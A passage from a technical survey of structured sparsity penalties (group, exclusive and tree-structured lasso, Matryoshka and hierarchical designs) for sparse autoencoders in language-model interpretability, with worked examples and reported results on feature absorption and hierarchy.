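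When two blocks split a feature, they divide its subspace into nearly orthogonal parts, whereas an SAE's atoms divide a circle into arcs. Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 such pairs of blocks through training. Both blocks began to learn the same feature at about the same time, overlapped for a while and then moved apart. Jerpelea and Ananthram suggest that each block learns mostly from the inputs on which it is active, which reinforces any difference between the two, but they say they don't fully understand the process.

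Their remedy, Tournament Top-K, selects blocks in order from the longest coefficient vector to the shortest, skipping any block whose subspace overlaps too much with one already selected. Two blocks that share a feature can then no longer each reconstruct part of it on the same input, so each has to learn to reconstruct the whole feature, which brings their subspaces closer together. Once the overlap passes a second, higher threshold, the block that has won more often permanently excludes the other. On the artificial data with correlated features, the share of well-recovered manifolds rose from 0.77 to 0.90.

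The rule relies on different features having nearly orthogonal subspaces, as they do in the artificial data because the embeddings are random. In a real network, related features may overlap and occur together, and the rule could then suppress a feature that is present. Jerpelea and Ananthram report no test of the rule on a real model, but they trained ordinary block-sparse featurizers on DINOv3 and CLIP (which embeds images and text in a common space) and found that most features were spread over several blocks.

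Blocks of equal size fit features of different dimensions poorly. In one case, a three-dimensional block represented three separate one-dimensional features. Jerpelea and Ananthram therefore tried a mixture of one-, two- and three-dimensional blocks. The larger blocks were selected too often because their coefficient vectors were longer. Dividing each length by the square root of the block's size, a correction similar to Yuan and Lin's, favoured the one-dimensional blocks instead. Two other selection rules also failed. The right assignment of features to blocks would have had a lower loss than blocks of equal size, but training couldn't reach it because moving a feature to another block raises the loss for a long time before lowering it.

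Dalili and Mahdavi's singular-value penalty is a gentler way to get blocks of different sizes, since it starts with large groups and shrinks them. In an artificial test, it reduced the average rank of groups matched to one-dimensional features from 7.1 to 4.2, which is still well above the ideal of 1, and left groups for eight-dimensional features almost unchanged.

### Groups across paired inputs

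The group lasso can also tie together the codes of two inputs. CLIP gives an image and its caption similar embeddings, yet an SAE trained on both often represents them with different latents, some active only for images and others only for text. Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*, add a penalty on the codes z and w of each pair:

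Σᵢ √(zᵢ² + wᵢ²)

Each group pairs a latent's activation in the image code with its activation in the caption code. The penalty is 1.41 if the image and caption both activate latent 5 with strength 1, but 2 if they activate different latents with that strength. During training, the method also masks the same random set of latents in both codes, so both inputs must be encoded with the remaining latents.

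Here the groups are known in advance, as in the classical theory, because the dataset pairs each image with its caption. There is also no rotational ambiguity, because each latent still has one direction in the dictionary, and a rotation that mixed the image's coefficient with the caption's would change both reconstructions.

Kaushik and colleagues tested whether the codes preserve the match between images and text by assigning each image to the class whose name had the most similar code. The figures are the share of correct answers:

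| Codes | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 0.657 | 0.418 | 0.303 |
| Group penalty | 0.808 | 0.526 | 0.354 |
| Group penalty and masking | 0.842 | 0.554 | 0.373 |
| Original CLIP embeddings | 0.916 | 0.687 | 0.686 |

In a similar model for music and text, the group penalty raised genre recognition accuracy from 0.376 to 0.705, close to the 0.710 achieved with the original embeddings. Adding the masking lowered accuracy to 0.672.

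They also prove that a dictionary with separate latents for images and text can always be replaced by one whose codes overlap for every pair, but the proof adds one atom per pair in the dataset, so it doesn't establish that a small set of shared concepts exists. The test results are better evidence, though the tests measure much the same agreement that the penalty encourages. An image usually contains details that its caption leaves out, and too strong a penalty could suppress the latents for those details or activate them for the text as well.

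## Exclusive lasso: making the members of a group compete

The group lasso activates the members of a group together. The exclusive lasso, which Zhou, Jin and Hoi introduced in 2010, discourages two members of the same group from being active at once. This would suit features that exclude each other, such as the possible languages of a text. *A dual Newton based preconditioned proximal point algorithm for exclusive lasso models* (2019) gives "elitist lasso" as another name for the penalty.

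### The penalty and its threshold

Divide the atoms into groups that don't overlap, and let z_g be the coefficients of group g. The penalty is the sum over groups of the squared L1 norm:

Ω(z) = Σ_g ‖z_g‖₁²

Suppose that atoms 1 and 2 form one group and atoms 3 and 4 another. Two codes with two active atoms each then have these penalties:

| Code | Lasso | Group lasso | Exclusive lasso |
|---|---|---|---|
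| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1.41 | 4 |
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The lasso doesn't distinguish between the two codes. The group lasso favours the one that uses a single group, and the exclusive lasso favours the one that uses both groups.

Take a group of orthonormal atoms that don't overlap with any other active atom, let uᵢ be their matches with the activation, and give the penalty weight λ. For nonnegative codes, the best coefficients satisfy

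zᵢ = max(uᵢ − λ Σⱼ zⱼ, 0)

where the sum runs over the whole group. Each member's threshold therefore rises with the total activity of its group. In ordinary sparse coding, atoms suppress each other only if they overlap, but here even orthogonal atoms do. With λ = 1, the matches used earlier to compare the lasso and the group lasso give:

| Matches u | Exclusive lasso |
|---|---|
| (4.8, 1.4) | (2.4, 0) |
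| (0.9, 1.2) | (0.2, 0.5) |
| (0.3, 0.4) | (0.07, 0.17) |

The weaker of two members stays nonzero if its match is more than half the stronger one's. Only the ratio of the two matches matters, so the third row is the second divided by three. The lasso and the group lasso both set the third row to zero.

### Known results

*Convex Relaxation for Combinatorial Penalties* (Obozinski and Bach, 2012) starts from a rule about which atoms are active and derives the tightest convex relaxation, the largest convex function that never exceeds the original penalty. Counting active atoms leads to the lasso, and counting active groups leads to the group lasso. According to *Within Group Variable Selection through the Exclusive Lasso* (Campbell and Allen, 2015), requiring exactly one active member per group leads to the exclusive lasso. The same derivation gives the same penalty for "at most one", so the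 relaxation loses the difference between a group with one active member and a group with no active members.

Campbell and Allen studied the penalty in regression, where variables take the place of atoms. They proved that predictions converge to the true values as the number of measurements grows, if the variables are bounded, the noise is Gaussian and the penalty of the true coefficients stays below a known limit. The coefficients also converge if, in addition, no combination of the variables is close to constant. Their algorithm alternates between a step that reduces the squared error and a step that makes the members of each group compete, and its error after t rounds shrinks at least as fast as 1/t. These results do not guarantee one active member per group, and Campbell and Allen left open whether the method selects the right variables.

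The premise holds exactly in their best example. In nuclear magnetic resonance spectroscopy, each molecule has a characteristic spectrum whose position shifts slightly from sample to sample. Campbell and Allen built a dictionary of 33 molecules at 11 positions each and simulated a sample that contained each molecule at one position. After they kept one position per molecule, the squared error of the estimated concentrations was 1.07 for the exclusive lasso and 2.09 for the lasso.

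Gregoratti, Mestre and Buelga (2021), in *Exclusive Group Lasso for Structured Variable Selection*, proved that the penalty can recover the right support and signs. Their theorem requires active members in every group, in comparable numbers, and a condition on overlaps like the lasso's irrepresentable condition. In the limit of no noise and small λ, an inactive atom dⱼ in group g stays at zero if

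|dⱼ · w| < ‖z_g‖₁, with w = D_S (D_Sᵀ D_S)⁻¹ v

where vᵢ is the sign of zᵢ times the L1 norm of its group. If every group has one active member and all have the same strength, this is exactly the lasso's condition, so knowing the groups gains nothing.

In the two-dimensional example, one group could contain the atom for French text, d₁ = (1, 0), and the other could contain the atoms for legal text, d₂ = (0, 1), and text about money, d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). On French legal text, the lasso always activates the money atom by mistake. With these groups, the exclusive lasso avoids the mistake only if the legal feature is more than three times as strong as the French one.

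Gregoratti and colleagues found in simulations that the exclusive lasso did at least as well as the lasso, but they had expected no major gains because the structure is weak. We can estimate how weak with the measure used earlier for blocks, the sparsity plus the logarithm of the number of permitted supports. Dividing 4,080 atoms into 40 groups of 102, with one active atom allowed in each, reduces this measure from 262 to 225, or by 14 percent. Blocks of three reduced it by more than half.

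Smaller groups restrict the code very little. If 4,096 atoms form 1,024 groups of four, about 56 percent of all supports with 40 active atoms already have at most one per group. This also makes the groups hard to learn. The members of a block can be identified because they are active together, whereas the members of an exclusive group are rarely active together, which in a sparse code is true of almost any few atoms.

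### Why no group goes silent

If no group has more than one active member, the exclusive lasso equals the sum of the squared coefficients. This is the ridge penalty, which shrinks coefficients without setting them to zero. Campbell and Allen describe the exclusive lasso as a lasso within groups and a ridge penalty between them. For signed codes, Gregoratti and colleagues show that a group can be inactive only if the match between each of its atoms and the residual is exactly zero, which noise makes practically impossible.

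With nonnegative codes, a group can be silent if all its atoms match the input negatively, because a negative match can't activate an atom. But if a group has 16 atoms whose matches with the noise are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, it is silent on only one input in 65,536.

A further problem with a learned dictionary is that the ridge penalty favors duplicate atoms, as long as the copies are in different groups. If one atom has a coefficient of 1, its penalty is 1. If ten groups each contain a copy of that atom with a coefficient of 0.1, the total penalty is 0.1. This problem can't arise in regression, because the variables are given.

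Adding an ordinary L1 penalty lets groups be inactive, because a match then has to exceed a fixed threshold. But the penalty doesn't remove the reward for copies, whose coefficients still add up to 1. A TopK limit lets groups be inactive and also removes the reward for copies, because every copy uses up one of the k places.

### Which features exclude each other

The exclusive lasso assumes that every group has an active member on every input, ideally only one. The language of a text nearly fits this assumption, since most tokens belong to exactly one language. *LangFIR* (2026) searches for SAE latents specific to one language in order to steer the language of a model's output, and such latents would be natural members of a group.

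Even here the penalty can't determine the atoms. If exactly one language atom is active on every token, always with a coefficient of 1, adding the same vector to all the language atoms and subtracting it from the bias changes no reconstruction. An SAE may also need no latent for the most common language. Considering language alone, if more than half of the tokens are English, the geometric median in Dorrell's analysis is the English point. With a small L1 penalty, the bias then represents English and the other languages get latents. The group would be inactive on most tokens, even though every token has a language.

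The premise that every group has an active member fits most topics much worse. "Tennis", "chess" and "rowing" may exclude each other, but the great majority of tokens concern none of them. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, trained SAEs with 65,536 latents, of which 60 to 120 were active on a typical token. If these latents were divided into groups of 16, at least 97 percent of the groups would have no active member on such a token. For every group to have one, the groups would need more than 500 latents each.

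Researchers can use an existing SAE to check whether the features in a proposed group exclude each other, by counting the tokens on which none, one or several of the group's latents are active. They should compare the number of tokens with several active latents to the number expected by chance. Two independent latents that are each active on 1 percent of tokens are both active on only about one token in 10,000, so a low count alone is not evidence of exclusion.

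#### The days of the week

The days of the week exclude each other, but language models also represent them as a circle in a plane. The exclusive lasso and the group lasso recommend opposite decompositions. Suppose the seven days lie at equal distances on a circle of radius 1, and the dictionary has one atom for each. One can represent Thursday by its own atom, or by a signed mixture of all seven:

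| Code for Thursday | Group lasso | Exclusive lasso |
|---|---|---|
| One atom | 1 | 1 |
| All seven atoms | 0.53 | 1.65 |

With all seven atoms in one group, the exclusive lasso selects the single atom and the group lasso selects the mixture.

The choice between a block and an exclusive group can differ from feature to feature. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) analyses a model in which several latents can represent one multi-dimensional feature. If the features occupy orthogonal subspaces and no latent represents more than one of them, the loss splits into a separate term for each feature. An SAE could then use a block for the days of the week and an exclusive group for languages.

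The positions of real activations would be one kind of evidence. If they cluster at seven points, a day and a strength describe each activation compactly. If they also fill the arcs between the days, perhaps for words such as "midweek", two coordinates describe them better. Ambiguous contexts would also provide evidence. When both Monday and Thursday are plausible, a model might produce a weighted sum of the two points, which lies inside the circle. This would look like two competing categories, but a plain block would represent it only as a weak feature pointing towards some day in between.

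To test what the network uses, a researcher could move an activation from Tuesday to Wednesday in small steps along the circle. If later layers treat the days as categories, the output should switch abruptly at some point. If they use the angle, calculations such as "two days later" should shift smoothly with it. The answer may differ between layers, since a model has to name one day at the end even if it calculates with angles before that.

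### Competition between image regions

There seems to be no published test of the classical penalty on groups of language-model latents. *Non-linear, Sparse Dimensionality Reduction via Path Lasso Penalized Autoencoders* (2021) applied an exclusive lasso to an autoencoder's parameters instead of its codes. The closest recent test is *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, which applies the penalty to the codes of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that processes images and text, but makes regions of an image compete instead of latents.

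The method first sorts the patches of each image into regions, using their positions and how strongly the model's attention connects them. For latent j and region g, let s be the square root of the number of patches in the region on which the latent is active. The exclusive term adds up s over the regions, squares the sum, and averages over latents. The group term adds up s over latents and averages over regions. (Both use only whether a latent is active, so they don't shrink its strength.)

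Suppose a latent is active on four patches. If all four lie in one region, s is 2, so the latent contributes 4 to the exclusive term and 2 to the group term, before averaging. If they lie in four different regions, it contributes 16 and 4. Both terms therefore discourage scattered activity. The group term also adds little penalty for filling in a region, because going from one active patch to four in the same region only doubles it.

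The baseline was a TopK SAE with 256 active latents. To score a latent, the researchers found the region that best matched its active patches and divided the number of patches in both by the number in either. At layer 15, the average score rose from 0.516 with the baseline to 0.594 with the structured SAE, and the average gain over four layers was about 0.06. The structured SAE used 180 to 215 active latents and explained more than 99 percent of the variance. But the same clustering method produced the regions for training and for scoring, so the gain shows that the penalty works as designed but doesn't show that the regions are the model's own concepts.

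Removing one term at a time separates their effects:

| Penalty | Match with regions | Agreement within regions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.524 | 0.199 |
| Exclusive | 0.568 | 0.080 |
| Group | 0.522 | 0.211 |
| Both | 0.555 | 0.153 |

The second score measures how much patches in the same region share active latents. The exclusive term produces all of the improvement in the match with regions, but it makes the codes within a region less similar. Adding the group term partly restores this similarity, but it stays below that of the ordinary SAE.

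For latents that respond to both images and text, the inputs that activate each latent became more alike, in text as well as in images, even though the penalty applied only to images. At layer 15, the image score of these latents rose from 0.492 to 0.518. However, their share fell from 68 to 40 percent. The share of latents that responded only to images rose from 27 to 58 percent, and their image score fell from 0.479 to 0.441. Part of the improvement may therefore come from less coherent latents leaving the set that responds to both.

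### Competition without groups

TopK treats the whole dictionary as one group and keeps its k strongest latents active. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025) describes a variant that chooses the number of active latents for each input so that the code has about the same norm as the activation. Neither rule prevents any particular pair of latents from being active together. A researcher could add such a constraint by selecting the strongest latent in each group, then applying TopK to those selected. Each group would then have at most one active latent, and some could have none.

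*Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (2026) uses a softer form of competition. Its loss contains −log Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ), where the distance dⱼ measures how badly component j explains the input. The loss is low if at least one component explains the input well, and training mainly adjusts the components that already do so. This is close to "at least one per group" with the whole dictionary as the group.

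Matching pursuit, on which *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) bases an SAE, also makes atoms compete, but only if they overlap.

#### Orthogonality penalties

Orthogonality penalties act on the atoms instead of the codes. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) adds the squared dot products of all pairs of atoms to the loss of a TopK SAE. In an overcomplete dictionary this sum can't reach zero. Minimizing it doesn't guarantee distinct atoms either, because a dictionary that repeats every vector of an orthonormal basis equally often reaches the same minimum as the best-spread dictionary of that size.

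*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) instead penalises each latent's encoder weights for responding to the atoms of other latents. A penalty of zero would require the matrix ED to be diagonal, which is impossible with more latents than dimensions, as the proof of the amortisation gap showed. The penalty still greatly reduced the number of latents that never activate.

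OrtSAE, which Korznikov and colleagues introduced in 2025, penalises the cosine similarity between each atom and its nearest neighbour. This targets near-duplicates directly. Jin and colleagues extend the idea by taking into account how the two latents divide the inputs between them. Let Zᵢ be the vector of latent i's coefficients over a batch of inputs, j the latent with the most similar atom, and ρᵢ their cosine similarity, or zero if that is negative. For m latents, the penalty is

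(1/m) Σᵢ ρᵢ² (‖Zᵢ‖ + ‖Zⱼ‖)

Suppose that 100 inputs contain French text with strength 1, and that two latents have almost the same atom. If one latent represents all 100 inputs, the lengths of the two latents' activation vectors sum to 10. If each latent represents 50 inputs, the lengths sum to 14.1. The L1 norm is 100 in both cases, and so is the exclusive lasso if the two latents belong to the same group. Jin and colleagues penalise a pattern that the exclusive lasso accepts, in which similar latents are never active together. This pattern is correct when the latents represent different languages, but it is an error when they split one feature. The codes alone aren't enough to distinguish these cases, so Jin and colleagues rely on the similarity of the atoms.

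The days of the week are a difficult case for this criterion. Neighbouring days on the circle have a cosine similarity of 0.62, so an orthogonality penalty would push their atoms apart even though their similarity reflects the order of the days.

Jin and colleagues compared the methods on Gemma 2 2B, with 100 active latents and five training runs each. Overlap is the average cosine similarity between an atom and its nearest neighbour:

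| SAE | Overlap | Absorption | Prediction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.333 | 0.191 | 0.962 |
| OrtSAE | 0.104 | 0.082 | 0.962 |
| C²R | 0.099 | 0.066 | 0.963 |
| Matryoshka | 0.187 | 0.036 | 0.960 |

A prediction score of 1 would mean that the reconstructions leave the model's output unchanged. Both penalties on similar atoms more than halved absorption without visibly lowering the prediction score. The difference between the two penalties is within the variation across runs. When Jin and colleagues applied their penalty to all pairs of latents instead of nearest neighbours, absorption fell further but reconstruction became much worse. The Matryoshka SAE had the least absorption, although its atoms overlapped almost twice as much as OrtSAE's.

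## Tree-structured sparsity: a child feature only with its parent

A text that mentions a dog also mentions an animal, so a "dog" feature should never be active without an "animal" feature. Tree-structured sparsity enforces such implications between features. This is attractive for interpretability because ordinary SAEs tend to switch off the general latent when a more specific one is active.

### The rule and the penalty

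Arrange the atoms in a tree, so that every atom except the root has one parent. The ancestors of an atom are its parent, its parent's parent and so on up to the root, and its descendants are all the atoms below it. The rule is

zⱼ ≠ 0 ⇒ zᵢ ≠ 0 for every ancestor i of j

so the active atoms form a connected subtree that contains the root. Put the other way round, if an atom is inactive, so are all its descendants.

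Zhao, Rocha and Yu (2009), in *The composite absolute penalties family for grouped and hierarchical variable selection*, turned this rule into a penalty. For each atom j, let g(j) be the group that contains j and all its descendants. The penalty adds up the lengths of these nested groups:

Ω(z) = Σⱼ ‖z_g(j)‖

For a parent p with one child c, this is √(z_p² + z_c²) + |z_c|:

| Code (parent, child) | Lasso | Tree penalty |
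|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2.41 |

Adding the child to an active parent raises the penalty by 1.41, but adding the parent to an active child raises it by only 0.41. When the child is active, the slope of the penalty at z_p = 0 is zero, so a small amount of the parent adds almost nothing to it. Any nonzero match between the parent's atom and the residual therefore makes the parent active, as Zhao and colleagues proved for general hierarchies. A match of exactly zero has probability zero in continuous data.

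This result is weaker for nonnegative codes. In *Proximal Methods for Hierarchical Sparse Coding*, Jenatton, Mairal and colleagues (2010) warn that such codes may break the tree rule, because a parent with a negative match stays at zero while its child is active. Most SAEs have nonnegative latents, so the penalty alone would not guarantee that their latents follow the rule.

The penalty also assumes that children are weaker than their parents, since it counts each coefficient once for itself and once for every ancestor. Zhao and colleagues simulated a regression with ten variables and their 45 pairwise products, where a product should enter only after both of its factors. When no product had an effect, the prediction error was 1.5 with the tree penalty and 3.4 with the lasso. When some products had very strong effects, the error was 12.0 with the tree penalty and 11.5 with the lasso. It rose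 to 26.1 with a version of the tree penalty that uses the largest coefficient in each group instead of the length of the group's coefficient vector. The hierarchy was correct in all these simulations, so the penalty can predict worse than the lasso even when that condition is met.

### One pass from the leaves to the root

The group lasso can threshold each block separately because its blocks don't overlap. Jenatton and colleagues found that the same block soft-threshold also works for nested groups, which do overlap, if one applies it to the smallest groups first.

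In an example tree with orthonormal atoms, "animal" is the parent of "dog" and "cat". The matches with an activation are 3 for "animal", 5 for "dog" and 0.8 for "cat", and the threshold is 1.

1. The group that contains only "dog" shrinks from 5 to 4.
2. The group that contains only "cat" is shorter than 1 and becomes zero.
3. The group of all three atoms is now (3, 4, 0), which has length 5. Shortening it to length 4 gives (2.4, 3.2, 0).

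Other matches show how the result differs from the lasso's:

| Matches (animal, dog, cat) | Lasso | Tree penalty |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 5, 0.8) | (2, 4, 0) | (2.4, 3.2, 0) |
| (0.6, 1.8, 0.5) | (0, 0.8, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| (0.1, 5, 0.8) | (0, 4, 0) | (0.075, 3, 0) |

When the evidence for "dog" is weak, the lasso activates it without "animal", while the tree penalty sets "animal" and all its descendants to zero. When the evidence for "dog" is strong but "animal" barely matches, the tree penalty keeps "animal" at a tiny value. This satisfies the rule that a child is active only with its parent, but an interpreter could hardly call "animal" present.

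Starting with the root would give (2.49, 3.15, 0), which doesn't minimise the objective. Jenatton and colleagues proved that one pass from the leaves to the root gives the exact minimum, in time proportional to the number of atoms. When atoms overlap, this pass replaces the soft threshold T in the iterative lasso solver described earlier. On an image with 262,144 coefficients, the pass took about 0.013 seconds, seven to eight times as long as ordinary thresholding.

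### Images and text

Wavelets, which are small wave patterns at a range of scales, fit naturally into a fixed tree. Each coarse pattern covers the same part of the image as several finer ones, which become its children. When Jenatton and colleagues removed noise from 12 standard images, the tree penalty worked better than the lasso for both kinds of wavelet they tested and at all five noise levels. At a medium noise level, it reduced the squared error by a little over a fifth.

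In a second experiment they fixed only the shape of the tree and learned the atoms from image patches. They then used the atoms to fill in missing pixels in patches scaled to length 1. With half the pixels missing, the squared error was 0.186 with the tree and 0.193 with an unstructured dictionary of the same kind. With 90 percent missing, the errors were 0.659 and 0.721, so the tree helped more when the data determined less of the answer.

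The learned atoms near the root showed coarse patterns, and those near the leaves showed fine ones. Mairal, Jenatton and colleagues (2011) note in *Learning Hierarchical and Topographic Dictionaries with Structured Sparsity* that children often looked like sharper versions of their parent. They also observed that the atoms can adapt to fit an arbitrary structure. A sensible-looking hierarchy is therefore weak evidence that the data contain that particular tree.

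Jenatton and colleagues represented 1,714 papers from a machine learning conference by their word counts and learned a tree of 13 topics. Common function words appeared at the root, and subfields such as neuroscience and optimisation appeared below it. The tree made the topics easier to survey, but it did not make the codes more informative in another test, where a classifier had to tell postings about atheism from postings about religion. The classifier did about equally well with tree-structured and unstructured codes, and better with the raw word counts (90.9 percent correct).

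### Fewer measurements for a known tree

As with blocks, counting the permitted supports shows the theoretical gain. *Structured Compressed Sensing* (2011) bounds the number of tree-shaped supports with k atoms by Cᵏ/k for some constant C. The logarithm of this bound grows in proportion to k and doesn't depend on the total number of atoms, m. *Model-Based Compressive Sensing* (Baraniuk, Cevher and colleagues, 2008) proved that the number of random measurements needed to recover the code is therefore only proportional to k, whereas ordinary sparsity requires a number proportional to k log(m/k).

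Their algorithm alternates between estimating the code and replacing the estimate with the nearest tree-shaped one. It requires D to nearly preserve the lengths of sums of four tree-shaped codes, with an isometry constant of at most 0.1. After i rounds, the error is at most 2⁻ⁱ times the length of the code plus 15 times the length of the noise.

In a network, the d coordinates of an activation correspond to the measurements. We can compare the gain with that of blocks by again adding the sparsity to the logarithm of the number of permitted supports. If any 40 of 4,095 atoms can be active, this sum is about 262. If the atoms form a binary tree with 12 levels, *Forest Sparsity for Multi-channel Compressive Sensing* (2012) bounds the number of supports by the 40th Catalan number, about 3 × 10²¹, which reduces the sum to at most about 89.

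Categories of concepts usually have more than two members, which makes the gain smaller. With 64 parents that each have 63 children, the sum is about 188, a reduction of 28 percent instead of 66 percent.

The guarantee also assumes that the tree is correct. Baraniuk and colleagues showed that small departures from the tree have little effect. For an arbitrary code, however, the algorithm needs as many measurements as ordinary sparse recovery, and even then it only comes within a constant factor of the best tree-shaped approximation, which may be poor if the tree is wrong.

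### Why the parent falls silent

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) first described feature absorption. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a latent for female names. If another latent specialises in the name "Lily", the sparsity penalty pushes the general latent to respond to every female name except "Lily".

A small example shows where the incentive comes from. Let a network represent "animal" by p = (1, 0) and whatever distinguishes dogs from other animals by c = (0, 1). Text about a dog then produces p + c = (1, 1), and text about any other animal produces p. A dictionary can contain p and c, or it can contain p and a merged atom (0.71, 0.71). Both reconstruct everything exactly, but their L1 norms differ:

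| Dictionary | Other animals | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| p and c | 1 | 2 |
| p and the merged atom | 1 | 1.41 |

The merged atom saves 0.59 on every text about dogs. It needs no extra room in the dictionary, because c never occurs alone and so doesn't need its own atom. But the "animal" latent then stays at zero on texts about dogs. A researcher who used this latent to find texts about animals would miss all of them, and couldn't notice the gap by reading the texts on which the latent is active.

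A penalty on the number of active latents creates the same incentive, since the merged atom needs one latent instead of two. TopK doesn't, provided that k is large enough for both latents to be active. This fits Peng and colleagues' finding that lost parents returned when more latents could be active. For the L1 objective, Dorrell's conditions rule out a strict hierarchy at any optimum, so better training alone can't solve the problem.

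### Testing the tree rule on the example

If the tree makes the second atom a child of p, the tree penalty for dogs is 2.41 when the child is c and 2.83 when it is the merged atom, whose coefficient now counts twice. The tree penalty therefore favors c, whereas the lasso favors the merged atom. But the penalty is lower still with some mixing. Among exact reconstructions, it reaches its minimum of 2.30 when the child's atom contains 0.31 units of p for each unit of c. The parent's coefficient then falls from 1 to 0.69, so the parent is still active.

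This protection disappears if the merged atom can be placed elsewhere. As a separate root, its penalty is again 1.41, less than that of any parent-child pair. When training determines where each atom goes, the penalty therefore prevents full absorption only among atoms that are already in the right places in the tree.

Some SAE designs instead use a gate, which sets the child to zero unless the parent's activation is above zero. Even a tiny parent activation satisfies the gate. The SAE could represent a dog by the merged atom with strength 1.41 and "animal" with strength 0.01, for an L1 norm of 1.42 and almost no error. The parent would then be active on every text about dogs but contribute almost nothing.

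Researchers could detect this by comparing the parent's average strength on inputs with the child to its average strength on inputs without it. In the example, the ratio is 1 for the correct dictionary and 0.01 for the one in which the parent is barely active when the child is present. To prevent this, the training objective has to reward the parent for contributing its share of the reconstruction.

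### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues introduced such an objective in 2025. Their Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, divides the latents into levels. The first level must reconstruct the activation by itself, the first two must reconstruct it together, and so on. If x̂ₗ is the contribution of level l, the loss is

Σₙ ‖x − (x̂₁ + … + x̂ₙ)‖²

Suppose p is on the first level and the second atom is on the second level. On a text about a dog, the first level has a squared error of 1 if p is active with strength 1, and 2 if p is silent. By silencing p, absorption now adds 1 to the loss and saves only 0.59 times the weight of any remaining L1 penalty.

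The same term creates a different problem. The first level is a small SAE that lacks latents for most features, so the term encourages hedging, as described earlier, by mixing some of c into the atom for p. The loss of the second level discourages this mixing, because the extra c causes errors on all other animals.

Tests of the Matryoshka design have given conflicting results. It had the least absorption in Jin and colleagues' tests, but more than a TopK SAE in Dalili and Mahdavi's first-letter test. Cao and colleagues found it clearly better than TopK. Like Dalili and Mahdavi, they used GPT-2 Small, but with 32 to 80 active latents instead of about 120. The benefit may therefore depend on the number of active latents or on how researchers divide the latents into levels.

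In the four-level version that Cao and colleagues trained, the first level held 6 percent of the latents (1,536 of 24,576) but accounted for 70 percent of those active on an average input (56 of 80). The design also doesn't record which latents belong together, so researchers have to infer parents and children from the latents' activity afterwards.

### A small SAE inside each latent

The hierarchical SAE in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* explicitly models the relation between parent and child features. It follows a finding by Park and colleagues that language models represent "corgi" as the sum of a vector for "dog" and a vector for what makes a dog a corgi. The second vector lies in a low-dimensional subspace specific to "dog".

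The top level is an ordinary TopK SAE with 32 active latents. Each latent has a small SAE with 16 or 64 sublatents in a subspace of four or eight dimensions. This small SAE runs only when its parent is active and keeps only its strongest sublatent. The design combines a tree with an exclusive group under each parent. One latent for marriage had sublatents for divorce and engagement.

A tiny parent activation isn't enough here, because the parent's output must be among the 32 largest. The loss also includes the error of the top level alone, with a weight of 0.1. In the dog example, absorption would add 0.1 to the loss and lower the L1 penalty, which has a weight of 0.001, by less than 0.001.

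The researchers trained the model on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, taken from Wikipedia articles in many languages. It matched the reconstruction of a standard SAE that required four times as much computation. It did much better than a standard SAE the same size as its top level, but this comparison favours the hierarchical design because it can use up to 64 coefficients, while the standard SAE uses 32.

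Absorption was lower than in the standard SAE and rose more slowly with width. The top-level latents were also less tied to one language. One test compared the eight strongest latents on the last token of 1,000 English passages and their translations. English and French shared 3.8 of the eight on average, versus 3.1 for the standard SAE, and French and Spanish shared 5.1, versus 4.4. Some latents remained hard to interpret, and the reconstruction was far from perfect.

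### Matching pursuit

The matching pursuit SAE of Costa and colleagues, described earlier, has no levels or gate. If it selects a parent first, a child only has to represent what the parent did not capture. On artificial data with a known hierarchy, it recovered the hierarchy, while a Matryoshka SAE could not fully reconstruct the data.

However, the order of selection doesn't ensure that the encoder selects the parent. If the dictionary contains p, c and the merged atom, their matches with p + c are 1, 1 and 1.41. The encoder selects the merged atom first, which fully reconstructs the input, so it doesn't select p.

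In Cao and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 Small, matching pursuit had the best reconstruction of all the designs but did significantly worse than TopK on absorption and splitting. Its latents were also harder to describe, and increasingly so as more of them became active.

### Learning the tree during training

The Tree SAE of Cao and colleagues combines the Matryoshka loss with a gate that keeps a child latent at zero unless its parent is active. It has two or four levels, and each latent's parent is either a latent on an earlier level or an imaginary root that is always active. The model selects the strongest latents on each level separately.

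A child whose parent is rarely active gets little training and may never become useful. The method therefore periodically moves these dead latents to other parents. For each parent, it adds up the loss on all inputs where that parent is active, then gives the next child to the parent with the most loss per child. If two parents have losses of 9 and 4 and there are three children to place, the first gets two and the second gets one. In a test run without these moves, 8 percent of the latents on one level were dead at the end, while with them almost none were dead after 40,000 steps. Cao and colleagues still name the number of dead latents as a weakness compared with other SAEs.

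The Tree SAE reconstructed activations better than the TopK and Matryoshka SAEs. It was about as good as the Matryoshka SAE on absorption and splitting, and better in small dictionaries of about 6,000 latents. Its latents were slightly more likely to be composites of other features.

Children of the same parent were active together less than 3 percent of the time. Cao and colleagues take this as a sign that the children represent different things, but in the sparsest two-level version only 6 of 18,432 children are active on an input, so most pairs would rarely be active together whatever they represented.

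### False parents

Researchers have usually looked for parents in an existing SAE by measuring activation coverage, the share of inputs activating the child feature that also activate the proposed parent. Cao and colleagues show that even perfect coverage can be misleading.

One latent was active on 20 percent of the tokens and had no recognisable meaning. Its atom pointed close to the direction in which activations vary most. By coverage it qualified as the parent of many latents, all unrelated to it. Another latent responded to words about time, such as "today" and "morning". Two of its supposed children were special cases of this, but a third responded to "Republican" and "Democrat", words on which the time latent was always weakly active. Both examples come from Tree SAEs, so a gate doesn't prevent unrelated latents from being paired as parent and child.

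Cao and colleagues therefore add a condition on the atoms. They train a linear classifier to detect when the child is active and take its weights d* as the direction of the child's concept. The score of a pair is

min(d*·d_child, d*·d_parent)

and it is high only if both atoms point partly towards the concept. The political latent fails this test because the time atom has little to do with politics.

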